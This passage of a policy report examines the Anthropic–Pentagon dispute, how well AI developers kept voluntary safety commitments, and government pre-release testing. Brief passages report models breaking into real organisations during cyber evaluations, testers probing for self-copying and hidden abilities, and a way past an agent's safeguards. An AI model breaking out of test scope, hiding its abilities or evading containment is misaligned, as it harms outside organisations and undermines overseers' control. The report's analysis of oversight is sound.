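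The concern that a model might refuse a task without warning applies to every supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If she is right, the department should test all its models for refusals and keep a second supplier ready. Excluding the one company that stated its limits openly does little to protect the department from unexpected refusals by other companies' models.

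Anthropic accepted that the department could buy from someone else, so the two sides were closer on the basic question than their language suggests. In her first order in March, the California judge also left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). The two sides disagreed over how much further the department could go, particularly whether it could stop contractors from using Claude in their work for it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about where the D.C. ruling could lead, and asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection is now a supply chain risk.

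### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. OpenAI says the department may use them for all lawful purposes. Under the contract, the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

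The clause on weapons largely restates existing rules, since Directive 3000.09 already requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force. OpenAI said the contract refers to these rules as they stood at signing, so loosening them later would not expand what the department may do with OpenAI's models. This could matter a lot because Trump has since ordered a revision of the directive.

OpenAI also said that it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared staff. If that description is accurate, OpenAI has more technical power to interrupt a military task than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, where it could not block anything. The department accepted this arrangement while describing Anthropic as a company that might disable its model in wartime. This suggests that the department objected more to a supplier claiming the right to forbid a lawful use than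 to the risk that a supplier could disable its model. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI.

Less is known about the other two agreements, xAI's and Google's. Press reports in February said that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems, and they mentioned no exceptions. In April, reports described a classified agreement that lets the department use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. None of the three companies appears to have published its full contract, so outsiders cannot check whether one clause tightens vague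 wording in another.

### Whether military practice changed

The dispute clearly changed which supplier the department chose. It also changed which uses the written terms permit. Anthropic's terms banned lethal autonomous warfare outright, while its rivals' terms, as far as is known, mostly defer to the law and the department's own policy.

It is unclear whether the wider permission changed what the armed forces do. A Pentagon spokesman said during the dispute that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits prohibited things the Pentagon would not have done anyway, and the argument was about who had the authority to prohibit them. The wider permission could matter later if the Pentagon fields the more autonomous systems anticipated in its April 2026 targeting doctrine.

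The evidence that the promise had an effect is much stronger for developers. Anthropic kept its two limits when it could have retained a large customer by dropping them. It told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was seeking emergency relief, and its stand may have won it goodwill elsewhere. Still, the sacrifice was real, and few of the promises in the military declarations seem to have required a comparable sacrifice from a signatory. But Anthropic might have refused the same uses even without a written policy, since its leaders said the limits reflected the purpose for which they founded the company.

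The department's pressure also partly worked, since Anthropic had dropped most of its other restrictions before the talks failed. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over the department. When several capable suppliers are available, one developer's limit applies only to its own product. Project Maven, for example, continued after Google withdrew.

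Anthropic's refusal may still have influenced its rivals' contracts. The terms reported for OpenAI and Google address the same two subjects, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance only after the public dispute. Employees of both companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. However, the department could easily have agreed to the wording, because the terms left it free to do what it said it already intended.

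## How far developers have kept their commitments

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon publicly tested two of the company's promises. Outsiders rarely see such a test, so researchers usually compare developers' promises with what the developers publish about themselves. The most thorough comparisons cover the commitments that companies made to the White House starting in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

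### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the eight commitments. These were broad, covering, for example, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), sharing information about risks, and research on harm to society. The researchers used the commitments' own wording to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met. Press reports and leaks did not count, so each score depended on what the company chose to publish.

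Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. About half of the final scores were passes, so two people awarding points at random would have agreed about half the time. The actual agreement was roughly midway between that and perfect agreement, which is reasonable for such vague promises but too low to rank companies that are only a point or two apart.

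Companies earned slightly more than half of the points on average, though the exact figure varies between versions of the paper. The journal's online abstract gives 52 per cent, the preprint by Wang and colleagues gives 53, and the published article gives both 54 and 53.3. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83 per cent). Apple came last with 4 (13 per cent), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

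| Indicator | Companies that passed, of 16 | Who passed, or how |
|---|---|---|
| Report the model's capabilities | 16 | All |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | All belonged to a US government consortium on AI safety |
| Report uses the model is unsuitable for | 15 | All but Apple |
| Share information with other companies | 9 | |
| Red-team for every risk the commitments list | 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic |
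| Share non-public information with the government | 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Anthropic |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 | None |

Companies most often earned the points that required little effort. Describing what a model can do helps to sell it, and every company earned the point for joining a forum, which did not require sharing anything there. Few companies passed the indicators that required more work or openness, as Downs and colleagues would expect of promises that carry no penalty for being broken. The pattern has exceptions. For example, no company earned the point for supporting public education about AI, although that also takes little effort.

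The agreements with the AI Safety Institute are a rare case in which the timing suggests that the commitments changed what companies did. The institute did not exist when the first companies signed the commitments, so this way of sharing information with the government must have begun later. But only two of the 16 companies that made the promise had such an agreement, so the promise was not enough by itself to secure one.

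### What the extreme scores hide

Eleven of the 16 signatories scored zero on their promise to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The published article by Wang and colleagues gives the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits the companies' scores. Five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 20.8 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each. If Google and Amazon met one each, the total is 8 out of a possible 48 points, or 16.7 per cent.

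Some companies may have scored zero because they withheld details of their defences that could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company passed each indicator, so some disclosure must be possible. Other signatories scored zero because the commitment suits them poorly, since they largely do not develop models and have few weights to protect.

The other low score, 34.4 per cent, was for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Secrecy is a poor excuse here, because the rewards companies promised, often called bug bounties, attract reports only if people know about them. Eight companies scored zero. Even companies that had a programme often excluded the flaws that matter most for safety. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article from the first anniversary of the commitments, the independent researcher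 Zach Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models. Those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. He thought such programmes arguably still complied, because the promise was so vague.

The highest average, 92.2 per cent for watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-generated audio and images, is misleading for a different reason. Only eight of the 16 companies develop models that produce audio or images. The other eight all received full marks, mostly because they had nothing to watermark, and they account for 32 of the 59 points that companies earned on this commitment.

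Points for watermarking that does not apply to a company also raise its overall score. For example, a company with 11 points out of 30, four of them awarded this way, would score 37 per cent. Without those four indicators, it would have 7 points out of 26, or 27 per cent. The eight companies that do make audio or images still averaged about 84 per cent on watermarking, higher than the average for any other commitment. Apple was the only one of the eight to score zero.

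The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company that signed them and never built such a model had promised little, but Wang and colleagues still scored its leading model. The September version avoided this problem by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### Early and late signers

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. The two-month difference in signing dates probably does not explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

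Individual scores varied more with the kind of company than with the date it signed. Inflection, a start-up, signed in July with OpenAI and Google but scored only 37 per cent, below the average for companies that signed in September. The other six July signers averaged 74.4 per cent. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. The ten signatories outside the forum averaged 40.7 per cent.

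The Forum might have improved its members' practices. It publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments, and its members can copy one another, as King and Lenox describe firms doing under industry codes. But four of the six founded it in the same month they signed, and companies that already took safety testing seriously had more reason to join. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

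The study estimates S₁, the share of signers that do what they promised. It cannot estimate N, because it includes no non-signers, or S₀, because it has no scores from before the signing. The researchers' automated search also went back to the start of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it had begun months before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done to keep it. They want these reports to make clear what a company changed, which a list of its current practices would not show.

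The evidence also stops three weeks before President Biden left office. Nobody formally cancelled the companies' commitments afterward. Scoring the same companies again would show whether they kept up their practices after the administration that requested the commitments had gone.

### What the Seoul signatories published

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the companies promised a document by a set date. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also agreed to explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold. If they could not keep the risks below it, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the text. According to Freshfields' *Seoul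 summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the thresholds were due before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

The table shows when each of the 20 eventual signatories published a safety framework. The first row comes from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), the second from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from shortly after the deadline, and the rest from a later METR count.

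| When the framework was on record | Companies |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic |
| Shortly after the February 2025 deadline | Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft only) |
| December 2025 | Nvidia |
| Still missing in December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Eleven of the 20 had therefore published something by about the deadline, and twelve by the end of the year. But three of those companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published their frameworks before they made the commitments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the commitments as drawing on the frameworks these companies had already adopted.

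The other 13 companies in the original group of 16 are a fairer test. Seven of them had published a framework by about the deadline, counting xAI's draft, and six had not. Several of the seven published in the days before the Paris summit. Companies working to their own schedules were unlikely to finish at the same time, so the promise probably affected when they published. It is less clear that they published only because of the promise, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compete with companies that already had frameworks and might have written their own a year later without it.

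The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added Nvidia and other signatories only on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, so these companies may have had little time to publish a framework. IBM had summarised its existing rules on AI and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks.

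Most of the others have no such excuse. By November 2025 none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found none at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish one. These companies may have frameworks that the public cannot read, although they promised in Seoul to publish them. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, must give a framework to the EU's AI Office.

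Comparing signers with non-signers gives only weak evidence of whether the commitments had an effect. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul and have published no safety framework, which is consistent with an effect, but two companies are too few to establish one. Evidence from 2026 onwards is also harder to interpret, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, so an American company may be keeping its framework online only to comply with the law.

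### Three ratings of the same frameworks

A company can publish a framework that leaves out some of what it promised in Seoul. In December 2025, METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine common elements, recording whether each element was present but not grading its quality. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, some kind of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

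Only six of the 20 signatories had all three of these elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. On a strict reading, only those six had published what they had centrally promised in Seoul. A more generous count could include Amazon and xAI, which had thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, because the wording allows thresholds that do not refer to capabilities. The strict count has probably fallen since. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally by July 2026.

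The same six frameworks contained all nine of METR's elements, but all scored below 50 per cent in a more demanding study. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation specialising in AI risk management, scored the twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

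The two groups reached such different results because they asked different questions about the same text. METR found accountability in all twelve frameworks because each one expressed some intention to oversee its own implementation. Stelling and colleagues asked who would do the overseeing. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Similarly, METR found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe", without a measurable condition.

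Stelling and colleagues set a high standard that is partly their own, since the criteria follow a risk management proposal led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. It would be surprising if AI companies came close to the level of airlines and nuclear operators after two years, because those industries had decades of accidents to learn from. The scores also depend on judgement, and companies get credit for including a commitment in the document without any assessment of how well it would work.

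One result avoids most of these objections because it compares the companies with each other. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The difference is greatest in governance, where such a company would score 75 per cent against a median of 20. Naming a risk officer, for example, requires no scientific breakthrough, and Anthropic had already described such a post in detail.

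The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader index that grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades for the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades. This table shows each company's results alongside the number of METR's nine elements in its framework.

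| Company | Signed in Seoul | METR's elements, Dec. 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 9 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 9 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 9 | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 9 | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | 6 | D | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No framework | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework | F | F |
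| Mistral | Yes | No framework | F | F |

All three comparisons put Anthropic first or level with the leaders, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because they were not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave their own grades, but for the framework grades the institute used SaferAI's set of indicators and consulted the evidence SaferAI had collected.

The ratings differ most for companies that have published no framework. METR and SaferAI left them out. The institute's experts gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, only one step below xAI, which has a framework. The institute explains that these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. Counting regulation is defensible if the aim is to judge how well the risks are controlled, but it makes the grade a poor measure of whether Z.ai kept its promise.

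The overall grades are an even weaker record of compliance, because they also cover military work, user privacy, answers to the institute's own survey, and whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. Few of these companies had made promises on those points. Mistral did not answer the survey and objected that the method does not suit developers whose models anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit for indicators about controlling access to a model, but an open developer can publish a safety framework as easily as a closed one.

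Ratings also go out of date quickly. METR's comparison covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. None of the three ratings can show whether a company follows its framework when a model approaches a threshold. A developer with a good framework can still publish a system card late. Outsiders can see that delay, but only someone with access to the developer's internal records, such as the independent compliance reviewers that some researchers propose, could check whether it keeps its other commitments.

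### The defence of voluntary commitments

Supporters of voluntary commitments do not usually claim that they are enough. People who spoke to Transformer called them a good first step because companies can act faster than legislatures, change course as they learn, and give policymakers a prototype. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon, said the White House commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with governments around the world. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) is severely critical, but acknowledges that the leading developers have built more safety infrastructure than any law required.

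The argument that voluntary commitments can be made faster than laws holds up fairly well. Anthropic published its framework more than two years before California required one, and the Seoul commitments led to several more within nine months. Legislators would have struggled to write detailed rules for such tests in 2023, when hardly anyone had run them. But the advantage was largest for companies that were willing to act anyway. Eight signatories produced no framework for severe risks in the year and a half after Seoul, and a law with the same deadline would at least have given someone the power to demand an explanation from them.

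The ratings give less support to the argument from experiment. If companies were learning from one another, the typical framework should move towards the best available. In late 2025 the median framework still scored only a third of what one combining all the companies' best practices would score. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions weakened a commitment with no clear justification. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company changed a commitment because it learned something or because the commitment was inconvenient. It may be too early to judge, since many of the frameworks were less than a year old.

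Supporters' strongest argument for the commitments is that they provide a base for later rules. California's law and the EU's code of practice both rely on safety frameworks, which developers first created voluntarily. Nobody can know what lawmakers would have done without these frameworks, but they had working examples to copy, and companies could hardly call the idea impractical. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments as a base for later rules. He also said that formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

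Vague wording in these documents also weakens laws that rely on them. Under the California law, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine may encourage companies to word their commitments more cautiously, because a promise only to consider a pause is much harder to break.

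## Testing before release and publishing the results

A safety framework describes a developer's tests in general terms. It protects people only if the developer applies it to each new model before release, and outsiders can judge the tests only if someone publishes the results.

### What the companies promised

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to test new models before release, partly through outside experts, and to publish a report on each significant new model. The commitments set no minimum time for the tests and no deadline for the report. At the first AI safety summit, held in Britain that November, leading developers also agreed to let governments test their models before release.

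The Seoul commitments of 2024 were looser about outside testing. Signatories agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". A company could keep the second promise by stating that no outsider had tested its model. The text lists a company's home government and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate" among the possible testers. Most of the leading signatories are American, so this wording allowed for Washington having a say in whether Britain could test their models, as it did in 2026.

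### How an outside test works

The developer first gives the external evaluator access that an ordinary customer account does not provide, including to a model that is not yet public. Testers need a version without safeguards to learn the worst that a skilled criminal could get out of the model, and the version that customers will use to learn whether the safeguards hold. Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US testing centre. The AI Security Institute, the British testing body, says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

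Testers also need time. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and one tester has a 2 per cent chance of finding it in a day's work. Four testers with five days each put in 20 days of work, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. With 30 days each, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real testers' chances change from day to day as they learn. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its latest models, compared with several months for GPT-4.

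Government testers concentrate on threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The British institute has also looked for early signs that models can copy themselves or hide their abilities during tests, according to its director (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). Other harms get less attention. The MP Anneliese Dodds complained in Parliament that the institute's pre-release work did not prevent Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to a transcript from Westminster Brief. But testing whether a model helps users build weapons would not reveal that problem, and the government has not confirmed that the institute tested Grok before release.

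The developer and possibly officials elsewhere in government see the findings, but the public depends on what the institute or the company chooses to publish. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether the institute had received the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such access, for commercial and security reasons (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But in June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had received Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers evidently name models when it suits them, so the public record probably over-represents the cases in which access went well.

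The developer decides what to do after the test. Neither the British institute nor its American counterpart can order a fix or block a release under these agreements, so they have to persuade the developer to act on their findings.

### The record of the two government institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had yet to give AISI a model before release. According to NIST, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which planned to work with AISI to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

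Late in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They published their findings on the Anthropic model about four weeks after its release, and those on o1 about two weeks after. The developers could therefore use the results when deciding whether to release the models, but the first customers had to decide whether to buy before the results were public.

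The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but its core work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The article describes these five companies as every major American frontier developer, but this omits Meta. In Britain, Google DeepMind began a research partnership with AISI in late 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have agreements with the British government that include working with the institute.

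The American agreements outlasted the administration that first asked for them. Companies kept giving access after President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, so that order cannot explain why the practice continued. The companies may have felt bound by their promises, but they also get free security work from specialists, some of whom know about classified threats, and the goodwill of a government that buys their products and could regulate them.

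AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The totals are not comparable, because CAISI may evaluate one model several times. Both totals also include tests done before and after release, and some of the tests after release require no commitment from the developer. For example, in September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download.

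CAISI also depends heavily on politics. It has no permanent basis in law, and its new director, Collin Burns, lost the post in 2026 after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director that it had waited almost two months for a response to its request for a meeting. If MPs struggle to question the institute, it is hard for them to check whether its advice changes anything.

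### Findings that led to fixes

Some outside tests led developers to change their products. CAISI found a way past the security protections of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Beaumont reports that AISI's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses, and that its work with developers improved their safeguards. NIST credits CAISI's research and evaluations, carried out with AISI, with specific security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

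The timing of the institutes' access also matters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes access at various stages of a model's development. Early access lets a developer redesign a safeguard before promising customers a release date, whereas a flaw found in the last week before release is more likely to get a quick patch.

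These cases are among the best evidence that a voluntary arrangement has changed what a developer releases. A tester reported a flaw and the developer then fixed it, which is a much shorter causal chain than the one from a summit declaration to a ministry's policy. The developer might have found the flaw itself later, but customers would have used the weaker product in the meantime. However, the institutes and the companies are the only sources for these accounts, and both benefit from reporting success. Neither publishes a list of findings that a developer chose not to act on.

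### Washington's voluntary framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that added a second route for government testing, this time limited to cyber capabilities. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it was to work as follows:

1. Agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities.
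2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the NSA decides.
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

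The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Thirty days is the maximum period of access, so a company that offers two days still counts as participating. An earlier draft reportedly provided for 90 days, according to TechTarget, which adds that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic that spring would give developers reason to take that possibility seriously.

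The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the text, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because attackers could use its tasks and developers could train their models to pass it. Neither reason explains withholding the rules on who takes part and for how long.

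Without those rules, outsiders can identify the five companies that have agreements with CAISI but not everyone who uses the newer framework. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official who told Politico that reviewing models before foreign partners receive them had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That implies at least OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models for some form of review.

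The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final say. This would add time and cost to a process that lasts at most 30 days, though the centres already have secure facilities and staff. The benchmark would also stay classified, so the public would still have to trust the assessors.

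### Britain loses its early access

In early September 2026 AISI found that a developer's past cooperation did not guarantee future access to its models. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

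Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then declined twice within a month to submit a model.

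The official's claim that American review had always come first is hard to check. AISI received Mythos, Fable and Astra before their release, so either American agencies had already finished reviewing them or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should require independent tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that withholding one model may be a single decision, since AISI had tested Astra days earlier. Politico's later report makes that less likely. But a British law would not have solved this case either, because Britain can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

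On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented.

Anthropic may not have broken any promise by leaving AISI out. Its account of its voluntary commitments names AISI, CAISI and METR among the outside organisations that have tested its models, but presents this testing as work it has done, not as a guarantee to each organisation. The episode does show that the developers' own government had control over AISI's access. Their public commitments stayed the same throughout September, but a request from that government was enough to put the access in doubt.

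### When system cards appeared

The table shows whether and when developers published system cards for some of the disputed releases of 2025 and several leading ones since.

| Model | Release | System card | Company's explanation | AISI access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, with a fuller report on 28 April | The first release was "experimental" | No |
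| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model | Unconfirmed |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | None known | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | Same day | No delay | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | Same day | No delay | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | June 2026 | No delay known | Yes |
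| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | By early September 2026, to selected US organisations | Date unconfirmed | None known | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | From 3 September 2026, in stages | Date unconfirmed | None known | Yes |

Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after the release, and the fuller report came after 34 days. Google said it had tested the model and would publish a card once the model was generally available. But anyone could use the model for free within days of the "experimental" release, so the label made little difference to the risk for the public.

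In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its safety reports on a set timetable and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that AISI was among those that had tested Gemini 2.5, but TIME reported that the company had shared the model with AISI only after the March release.

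The parliamentarians were right that Google delayed publishing its model card, but their claim that it broke its commitments was weaker. Neither set of commitments gave a deadline for publishing a card, and the Seoul text let companies withhold sensitive details. Google's best defence was therefore that its promise had been vague, which does little to justify the delay.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 also depended on a definition. The White House commitments covered models more powerful overall than those already available, and OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.1 its most capable model. The company later published some of its safety results on a web page, but users had no system card when they started to rely on the model for programming. xAI never signed the White House commitments, and the Seoul commitments did not expressly require a system card, so its six-week delay may not have broken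 any specific promise.

Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of release and gave AISI access beforehand, as a parliamentary question later noted. The change may be partly due to the letter, to the European Union's code of practice, whose rules for general-purpose AI took effect that August, or to a California law passed in September. Since January 2026, the California law has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. Model cards published on time in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that voluntary commitments work.

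### Cyber tests that reached real systems

Outside testing faced a different problem in summer 2026, when the tests themselves became dangerous. As late as December 2025, the UK government reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured cyber evaluations. It halted external cyber evaluations that summer and later resumed them. On 28 July, AISI stopped some evaluations of OpenAI models after its monitoring detected unusual activity. OpenAI reports that the institute contained the problem within about an hour of detecting it.

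Stopping was the responsible choice in both cases, but the voluntary commitments do not settle whether a company whose outside evaluations are on hold should delay its next release or go ahead with fewer independent tests. The problem will probably get worse as models improve, because testers learn most about a model's hacking skills by giving it realistic targets and room to act, which also makes an escape more likely.

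CAISI (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), the NSA and CISA have issued ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents. The practices include shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before an agent resumes work and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

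### Whether developers would have tested anyway

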